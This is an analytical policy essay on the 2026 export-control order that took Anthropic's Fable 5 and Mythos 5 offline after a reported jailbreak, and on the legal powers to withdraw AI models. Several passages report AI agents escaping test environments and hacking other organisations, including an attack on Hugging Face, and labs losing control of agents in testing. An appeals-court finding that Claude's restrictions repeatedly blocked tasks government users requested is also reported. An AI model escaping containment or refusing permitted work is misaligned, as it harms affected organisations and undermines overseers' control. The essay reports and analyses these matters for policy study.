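By the morning of Friday, June 12, the matter had reached Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who met with other officials to discuss a response. Most public information about the next few hours comes from anonymous sources.

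Officials told Politico that when they tried to reach Dario Amodei, they heard he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within an hour and 15 minutes, and that Anthropic offered other executives in the meantime.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". The source said the caller gave no further details. But an administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

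Amodei eventually took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Politico reports he treated the problem as a misunderstanding. He defended the safeguards and argued that a specific bypass did not carry the same risk as a broad jailbreak. The officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on a fix. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and a senior White House official said Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision". Lutnick was still talking to Amodei while the Commerce Department drew up the letter.

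The senior White House official said the export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. After Politico published its story, a person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging or asking, only a 90-minute deadline. The timeline doesn't settle which account is right. More than four hours passed between the 1pm call and the letter, which is enough time for pleading, but if officials first asked for Amodei at noon, they would have done most of their pleading with him after the ultimatum.

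### The directive and the shutdown

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21pm Eastern. It was an export control directive, a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before named technology may reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual licence before making either model available to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere.

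Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. The reason he gave was very general. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He based the order on a power in a 2018 export control law, which one specialist told Reuters had never been used before.

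Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, could still use Fable 5 at 9:01pm, more than three and a half hours after the letter arrived. He then ran a script that sent the model a short greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply at 9:57pm, and the next attempt, at about 9:59pm, returned an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8 instead. Willison's log covers only his own connection to Anthropic's API, but it fits the reports by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan that Fable 5 was offline by about 10pm.

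According to the Anthropic source, the company was given the 90-minute deadline by telephone at 1pm, so it expired at about 2:30pm, nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Some reports attach the deadline to the order itself. The Financial Times, for instance, wrote that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Both models were still running after the deadline passed. The log shows that Willison lost access about seven and a half hours after the deadline, and four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

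Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials demanded it, but withdrew them the same evening after receiving a legal order. In the published accounts, officials complain about the company's attitude during that afternoon's calls, but not about how long it took to obey the order.

### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick did not order a general shutdown, and Reed Albergotti writes in Semafor that Anthropic therefore "chose" to remove the models from the market completely. Anthropic says it had no other way to comply. In its later account, the company stresses that verifying nationality was difficult and that the order took effect immediately.

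US export rules include the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as sending the technology to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of a foreign person used in the letter covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. (Lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all.)

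To apply the order user by user, Anthropic would have needed to know each person's citizenship and, for non-citizens, their immigration status. An IP address shows only roughly where someone is. A French engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa would connect from a US address, but the order barred her. Since Lutnick also required a licence for any destination outside the country, the letter's wording seems to have barred an American in Paris from using Fable 5 too. Many people also reached the model through other companies' products, where Anthropic might not know who they were.

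The order also disrupted work inside Anthropic, where many foreign-born staff needed access to the company's models, according to Axios.

The argument from nationality checks is less obvious for Mythos 5, because Anthropic already knew which organisations had it and could in principle have kept it running for the American ones. But those organisations employ foreigners, and Anthropic would have had to rely on each organisation to exclude them that same evening. The government's letter two weeks later suggests that this was a real obstacle, because when Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for approved organisations, he expressly included "their foreign national employees".

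Even the NSA's red teams, which attack systems to test them, appear to have lost access to Mythos. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), they could no longer use it because their permission came through Project Glasswing. The Financial Times, however, reported that the Pentagon and other US agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models after the order. The two reports may refer to different agencies or versions of Mythos, but neither is detailed enough to tell.

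### Anthropic's account and the administration's

Anthropic published its account on the evening of June 12. It wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It had also read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and found that other public models could do the same work. Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but only under a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

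Anthropic knew about Amazon's finding because Amazon had told it, and by the evening it could describe the technique in its own statement. The complaint about missing details therefore applies only to why the government considered the finding a national security threat, which Anthropic says the government still had not explained when the letter arrived.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI and still co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side the next day in a post on X. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks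 accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although the company had argued for regulating Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Sacks is the most prominent named person to claim that Amodei refused, but he presented his account as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. Politico does not name him among the participants in the calls. Unnamed officials support him to different degrees. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially said it would do nothing because the issue was not real. Politico's sources say Amodei asked for time and made no commitment. People close to Anthropic deny that the company refused to fix anything.

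This conflict may come partly from the choice officials offered, which was to fix the flaw or remove the model. Security experts told the Financial Times that a repair of this kind would take weeks of research. With a 90-minute deadline, the only real option was to withdraw Fable 5 first and repair it later. Amodei could decline to withdraw the model and still be willing to work on a repair, but an official who wanted it offline that afternoon would have heard a refusal. The evidence supports Sacks on the first point, since Anthropic kept both models running until it had an order. On the second, neither side has published a record of the calls.

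Anthropic judged the jailbreak's danger by what it had produced, which was help with minor flaws that weaker models could also find, while officials judged it by the capabilities the safeguards were holding back. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because none had passed the bar set by Mythos. On that view, it mattered little that GPT-5.5 could find the same bugs, since it had no comparable capabilities for its safeguards to hold back.

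Within a week, President Trump spoke more favourably of Anthropic than his officials had, after they described recklessness and a lack of seriousness. In an interview that Axios posted on June 19, he said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that Amodei had responded very quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports the remarks as being about Anthropic's behaviour after the order, so they don't directly contradict the complaints about the calls before it.

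### The suspicion of Chinese access

Another possible motive has much weaker support. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor, reported, citing one unnamed person, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The article said it was unclear which organisation had gained access, how, or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials did not raise Chinese access during the conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls, and that the company blocks use of its products from inside China.

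The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. A day later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Semafor had reported that the Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5*, published by The Next Web, mentioned only a concern that such a group might get into Mythos through the exploit, and warned that the sourcing was anonymous. Albergotti's updated article reports suspected access to Mythos but does not connect it to the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter, the only official document on the matter, named China among the countries whose military intelligence services might use the models in future. As reported, the letter did not allege that any already had.

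Critics suspected a different motive. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security. Sacks insisted the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth connected the two, writing on X that his department had already thrown Anthropic out and that every passing day proved it right. Hegseth does not appear in the reported accounts of the decision, so his post is better evidence of the mood in the administration than of why Lutnick signed the letter.

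### Mythos 5 returns before Fable 5

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The government's terms were unclear. A US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the standoff, but other press accounts said officials were demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. Around the same time, Anthropic's head of international business told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would be back "in the coming days".

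Lutnick first eased the restrictions on Friday, June 26. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place against the model's diversion. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in force.

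Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. Anthropic protects Mythos 5 mainly by controlling who can use it, and the government could check a list of users. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got past.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. On June 30, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. The official reason was that Anthropic had addressed the risks in close coordination with the government. The Next Web notes that several outlets also credited industry criticism and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals, but it treats this as their analysis rather than an official explanation.

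Fable 5 returned on July 1 in Anthropic's own products around the world, while the company was still restoring it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. For the first week, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. The model had been available for a little over three days when the order took it offline for more than 18 days.

Some former users of Mythos 5 did not regain access straight away. Once the controls were lifted, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve its other Glasswing partners, but it was still consulting officials about their access.

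### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced four commitments to the government on the day the controls ended. It described them as a mixture of existing cooperation and new proposals.

The first concerns testing before release. When a new model materially advances the frontier in an area that matters for national security, Anthropic will give government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards so that they can test both independently before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them. Fable 5 had already gone through government testing, so this promise expands an existing practice. The extra access could still help, because the UK institute made its progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief first look, and testers with more time might find a problem before customers depend on the model.

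Under the second commitment, Anthropic will share information about safeguards quickly. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate, notify the appropriate officials, and let the government test any new protection it builds. It will also show officials its reports on malicious users before publication and take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June executive order set up. Of the commitments, this one most directly addresses what went wrong in June, when the White House learned of the jailbreak from Amazon. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", and it considered Amazon's finding minor, so it might not have reported that finding even under this commitment.

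The third and fourth commitments are broader. Anthropic will set up dedicated teams for joint research on AI security and provide significant computing power for the government's tests. It will also work with officials and other labs towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, which it hopes binding regulation will eventually replace.

Lutnick described the agreement differently in his June 30 letter. Frenkel and Swanson of the New York Times report that, according to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and to inform it of malicious activity. This list overlaps with Anthropic's four commitments, but Lutnick did not mention computing power or joint research teams in the reported parts of his letter, and Anthropic's commitments include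 no general duty to search for risks.

The mismatch could matter, because Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider his decision if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The commitments are therefore less voluntary than they look in Anthropic's announcement. None of the four gives the government a formal veto over a release, but the Commerce Department can threaten to restore the licence requirement if it believes Anthropic has broken one. Neither the announcement nor the published accounts of Lutnick's letter mention any promise from the government in return, such as advance notice of a new order or a written explanation of the threat behind it.

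## Which authorities can order a model off the market

Lutnick could threaten to restore the licence requirement because of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Congress did not design the Act to regulate the safety of AI models, so the department can use it to restrict a model only by treating the model's use as an export.

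### A licence requirement by letter

When BIS wants to control a technology generally, it usually publishes a rule. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter to notify it that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to consult the public. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

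*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using either ground to require a licence for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

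The department had to give little explanation beyond the general risk that Lutnick cited in his letter. In July, BIS Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. Kessler also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

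Four House members, two from each party, had already asked for the evidence. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated June 18, they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler reportedly answered by comparing letters with licences, but that comparison doesn't settle whether the department skipped that separate process.

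A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Suing is difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The company has to make a harder argument, for example that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

On June 23, Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its statutory authority, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once access returned, which left the question unresolved. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial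 AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Under the export rules, a company makes a deemed export only if it releases controlled technology or source code. The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something. A customer of a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights.

Several lawyers doubt that the rules cover ordinary access. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology itself. BIS also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that export controls do not cover remote use of cloud software if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on the BIS website.

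Members of Congress have acted as if BIS lacks the power to regulate remote access to controlled items. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power. When two senators introduced their version, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) said that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access".

Commerce could argue in reply that a customer who can copy a model's abilities has in effect received the technology. A rival can do this by sending the model enormous numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can slowly work back from object code to the human-readable source code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning,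 the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model a controlled release.

The government has a better argument based on the models' answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework "facially plausible", partly because a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon could be information necessary to develop a controlled item. The company certainly releases those answers to the user. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. According to Mayer Brown, he also did not identify which controlled items the models would help someone build. Rozenshtein writes that Commerce could justify a ban on every answer only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, the factual point the two sides dispute.

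BIS had also moved towards controlling access before June. In 2025 it warned that providing access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the work might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in countries such as China, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. That guidance supports the government's case against users linked to a foreign military more than it supports an order that also stopped a hospital in Toronto from using Fable 5.

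The law applies most clearly to people who can handle the weights, and Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with them probably receive controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that an order limited to those employees would not affect ordinary customers, and might bar some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The case for controlling ordinary chat access worldwide looks considerably weaker, though no judge has ruled on it.

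### Helen Toner's objection and the case for speed

Even if the order was lawful, export control may be the wrong way to respond to a jailbreak. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it "very poorly suited to what they are trying to do" in the Financial Times article reprinted by The Irish Times. The order kept the models from foreign governments when allies were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. Toner also said developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks and the government should expect similar abilities in OpenAI's and Google's models.

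The tool is also hard to enforce on a cloud-hosted model. Officials who monitor exports of physical goods can check serial numbers, inspect storage sites and confirm that an item is where it should be. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a cloud-hosted model has no shipment to follow. A user can hide their location with a virtual private network, and nothing in the order stopped an American from sending the model's answers to a foreigner. Anthropic avoided both problems by shutting everyone out, but a narrower order would have run into them.

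The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. Loveless sets out the case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. On this account, the order gave defenders time, and a public rule would have come too late.

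This argument justifies a fast order better than an open-ended one. Lutnick imposed the requirement "until further notice" and set no date for reviewing the evidence. A short emergency suspension that expired unless the department published its reasons would have taken effect just as fast.

### The European Commission's power to recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also request that the provider comply with its duties under the Act or reduce a systemic risk. It has been able to enforce these provisions since August 2, 2026. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

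The Commission can first demand documents and evaluate the model, including through direct technical access. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate", which leaves the Commission more discretion over its most severe measure than one might expect. The Commission may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead of ordering measures.

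Article 94 of the Act gives providers procedural rights borrowed from EU product safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act sooner, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Providers can challenge decisions in the EU courts. In June, Anthropic did not receive detailed grounds or ten days to respond.

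A European recall would also be easier to carry out than the June order, because it would apply to the EU market regardless of users' nationality. A lab could block most EU users by location and billing address, much as OpenAI blocked Italy in 2023, and keep serving the rest of the world.

The Commission's powers may soon face their first serious test. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to this conduct, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission might have little power to act on a dangerous model until it is on the market. An investigation is also several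 steps short of a recall, and the Commission could settle for binding commitments or fines.

### What California and New York can enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, gives no official the power to approve a model or order it off the market. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

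The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company breaks the law if it fails to publish or report required information, makes certain false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. A lab that promised not to release a certain kind of model and then released it could therefore face a penalty. But because the lab writes its own framework, it takes less legal risk with a vague one than a strict one. It can also weaken a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons.

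New York came closer to regulating releases directly. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after she and legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. From January 1, 2027, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law allows it to recall a model, though officials would learn of some problems early enough to use other powers.

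### Asking a court to intervene

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ignored warning signs. He also alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

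Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. He wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the financial remedies: $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations.

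The penalties alone might hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every person the company had misled. The request for court orders probably matters more, and may explain why Bonta did not rely on SB 53, which provides for fines.

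As reported, the suit does not seek the withdrawal of any particular model. Bonta's complaint is mostly about how OpenAI develops and tests models, so if the suit succeeds, a court order might require stronger isolation or monitoring before testing begins. That could delay a release without removing anything customers already use. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

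Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, also in San Francisco. They asked for much more, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

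To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must have lost money or property because of the conduct, whereas Bonta, as Attorney General, can sue on the public's behalf. The nonprofits would also have to persuade a judge to stop an entire line of research across several companies, a far more drastic remedy than ordering one company to improve its tests. Both suits were less than a month old in early December. A court can issue a temporary order much sooner than a final judgment, but only if it finds reasons to intervene, and the companies can appeal.

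### Removing customers without removing the model

The government's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 shows another way to limit a model's reach. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, but Claude remained available to everyone else.

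The older law, section 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The law does not authorise the secretary to ban the supplier from other agencies or from contractors' unrelated business.

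Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the section 3252 designation and the wider bans on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and failed to follow the statute. The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum, and the record did not show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. A day after the designation, the official who had written the memorandum told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about a new contract.

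Lin also established that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it has supplied the model to the Pentagon's systems or to a contractor. The customer therefore has to carry out any forced withdrawal from those systems, and the Pentagon gave its own departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Ordinary Fable 5 customers had no transition period in June.

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation separately. Hegseth made it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). That court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion and noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from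 doing tasks government users requested. The judges also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The appeals court majority worried that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This need not contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, since a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. But the majority disagreed sharply with Lin's view that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticism, and instead saw the Pentagon as a customer rejecting a contract term it considered unacceptable.

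On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. In August, Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

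Losing customers can badly hurt a company even if its models stay online. Evidence before Lin suggested that reinstating the measures she blocked would cost Anthropic 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. A lab facing such losses might change its usage rules or release plans to keep a customer. Anthropic instead kept its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and went to court.

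| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | How fast it works | Reasons required | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence letter | US Commerce Department | Risk of military intelligence use abroad, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Immediately | Legal basis; no detailed evidence in the June letter | Licence application, or a lawsuit on limited grounds |
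| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Breach of duties or systemic risk; a recall must be "necessary and appropriate" | Normally after at least ten working days; sooner in an emergency | Exact grounds | EU courts |
| SB 53 (fines only) | California Attorney General | Missing reports, false statements, or breach of the lab's own framework | At the pace of a lawsuit | Proof in court | Defence and appeal |
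| RAISE Act (fines only) | New York Attorney General | Breach of reporting and transparency duties, from January 2027 | At the pace of a lawsuit | Proof in court | Defence and appeal |
| Court order under California business or nuisance law | A judge, at the request of the state or a qualifying plaintiff | Unlawful business practice or public nuisance | Weeks for a temporary order; often years for a final one | Evidence and a judicial finding | Appeal |
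| Supply chain designation (removes customers only) | US defense secretary | Risk that a supplier's product could compromise national security systems | Immediate exclusion; 180 days for removal in Anthropic's case | Written finding and notice to Congress under section 3252 | District court or the Washington appeals court, depending on the law used |

### Proposals for a blocking power

Anthropic has asked Congress to give the US government a power it lacks. In an essay published days before the June order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

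OpenAI's request in June was more modest. When it limited the launch of GPT-5.6, it said it would work with the administration on the framework in the June executive order and "a repeatable process for future model releases", as quoted by Mayer Brown. Such a process could make the government's expectations clearer without a new law. But it would depend on the administration in office, and if officials changed it, a company would have no statutory standard to rely on in court.

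Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure if Washington is going to control whether frontier models are available. The supply chain cases partly support this view. Section 3252 required Hegseth to make specific findings, so Lin could compare his actions with the law's requirements, and Anthropic won a preliminary injunction within weeks. But the appeals court deferred to the Pentagon under the other law, which shows that a written procedure won't necessarily protect a company when officials invoke national security.

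Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases. He called the executive order's voluntary route the current framework and warned that companies not following it now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal". Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies and said it should apply public rules equally to all.

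A statutory power would have its own problems. Outside assessment takes time, which is a serious drawback if officials believe that attackers are already using a jailbreak. An emergency exception would avoid that delay, but officials could come to use it in every case. A law that demanded safeguards nobody could bypass would block every frontier model. If the law left "unacceptable risk" undefined, an administration hostile to one lab could still treat that lab more harshly than its competitors.

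Commerce could remove some of the uncertainty without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary export classification for models that have them. Developers would then know before launch whether a model needed a licence. They would still have reason to dispute whether remote access is an export, and the classification would not cover the model's risks to American users.

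The Remote Access Security Act would address the first of those problems. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not voted on its version by July 30, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill. Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they cannot legally buy. But *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the bill could also change how BIS interprets its authority over access to AI models.

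The bill would leave most of the important choices to BIS, including which items and countries to control. It would therefore give an order like June's a stronger legal basis without adding the outside assessment or protection against favouritism that Amodei asked for.

A Senate bill comes closer to a licensing system. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy to examine models before customers come to depend on them. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request before deployment, or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing.

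## When the government asks and does not order

In late June 2026, the White House wanted OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Congress had given no agency the power to license AI models, but officials asked the company to limit the launch, and it agreed. Such a request is harder to refuse when the officials making it, or their colleagues, have a legal power that could force a similar result, because the company has to consider what might follow if it says no.

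Compliance with such a request can be called voluntary in two senses. In the legal sense, a company acts voluntarily if it could refuse without breaking any law. In a more demanding sense, it acts voluntarily only if it would have done the same even if nobody could have forced it. Observers can rarely check this second sense directly, because the company may want to present its choice as free and officials may want to deny having threatened anyone. But they can ask whether the government had the power to force compliance, how recently it had used that power, and what reasons the company gave at the time.

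### The executive order of June 2

The White House made its request while agencies were still designing a review process that President Trump had ordered about three weeks earlier. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, gave them 60 days, until August 1, to design it.

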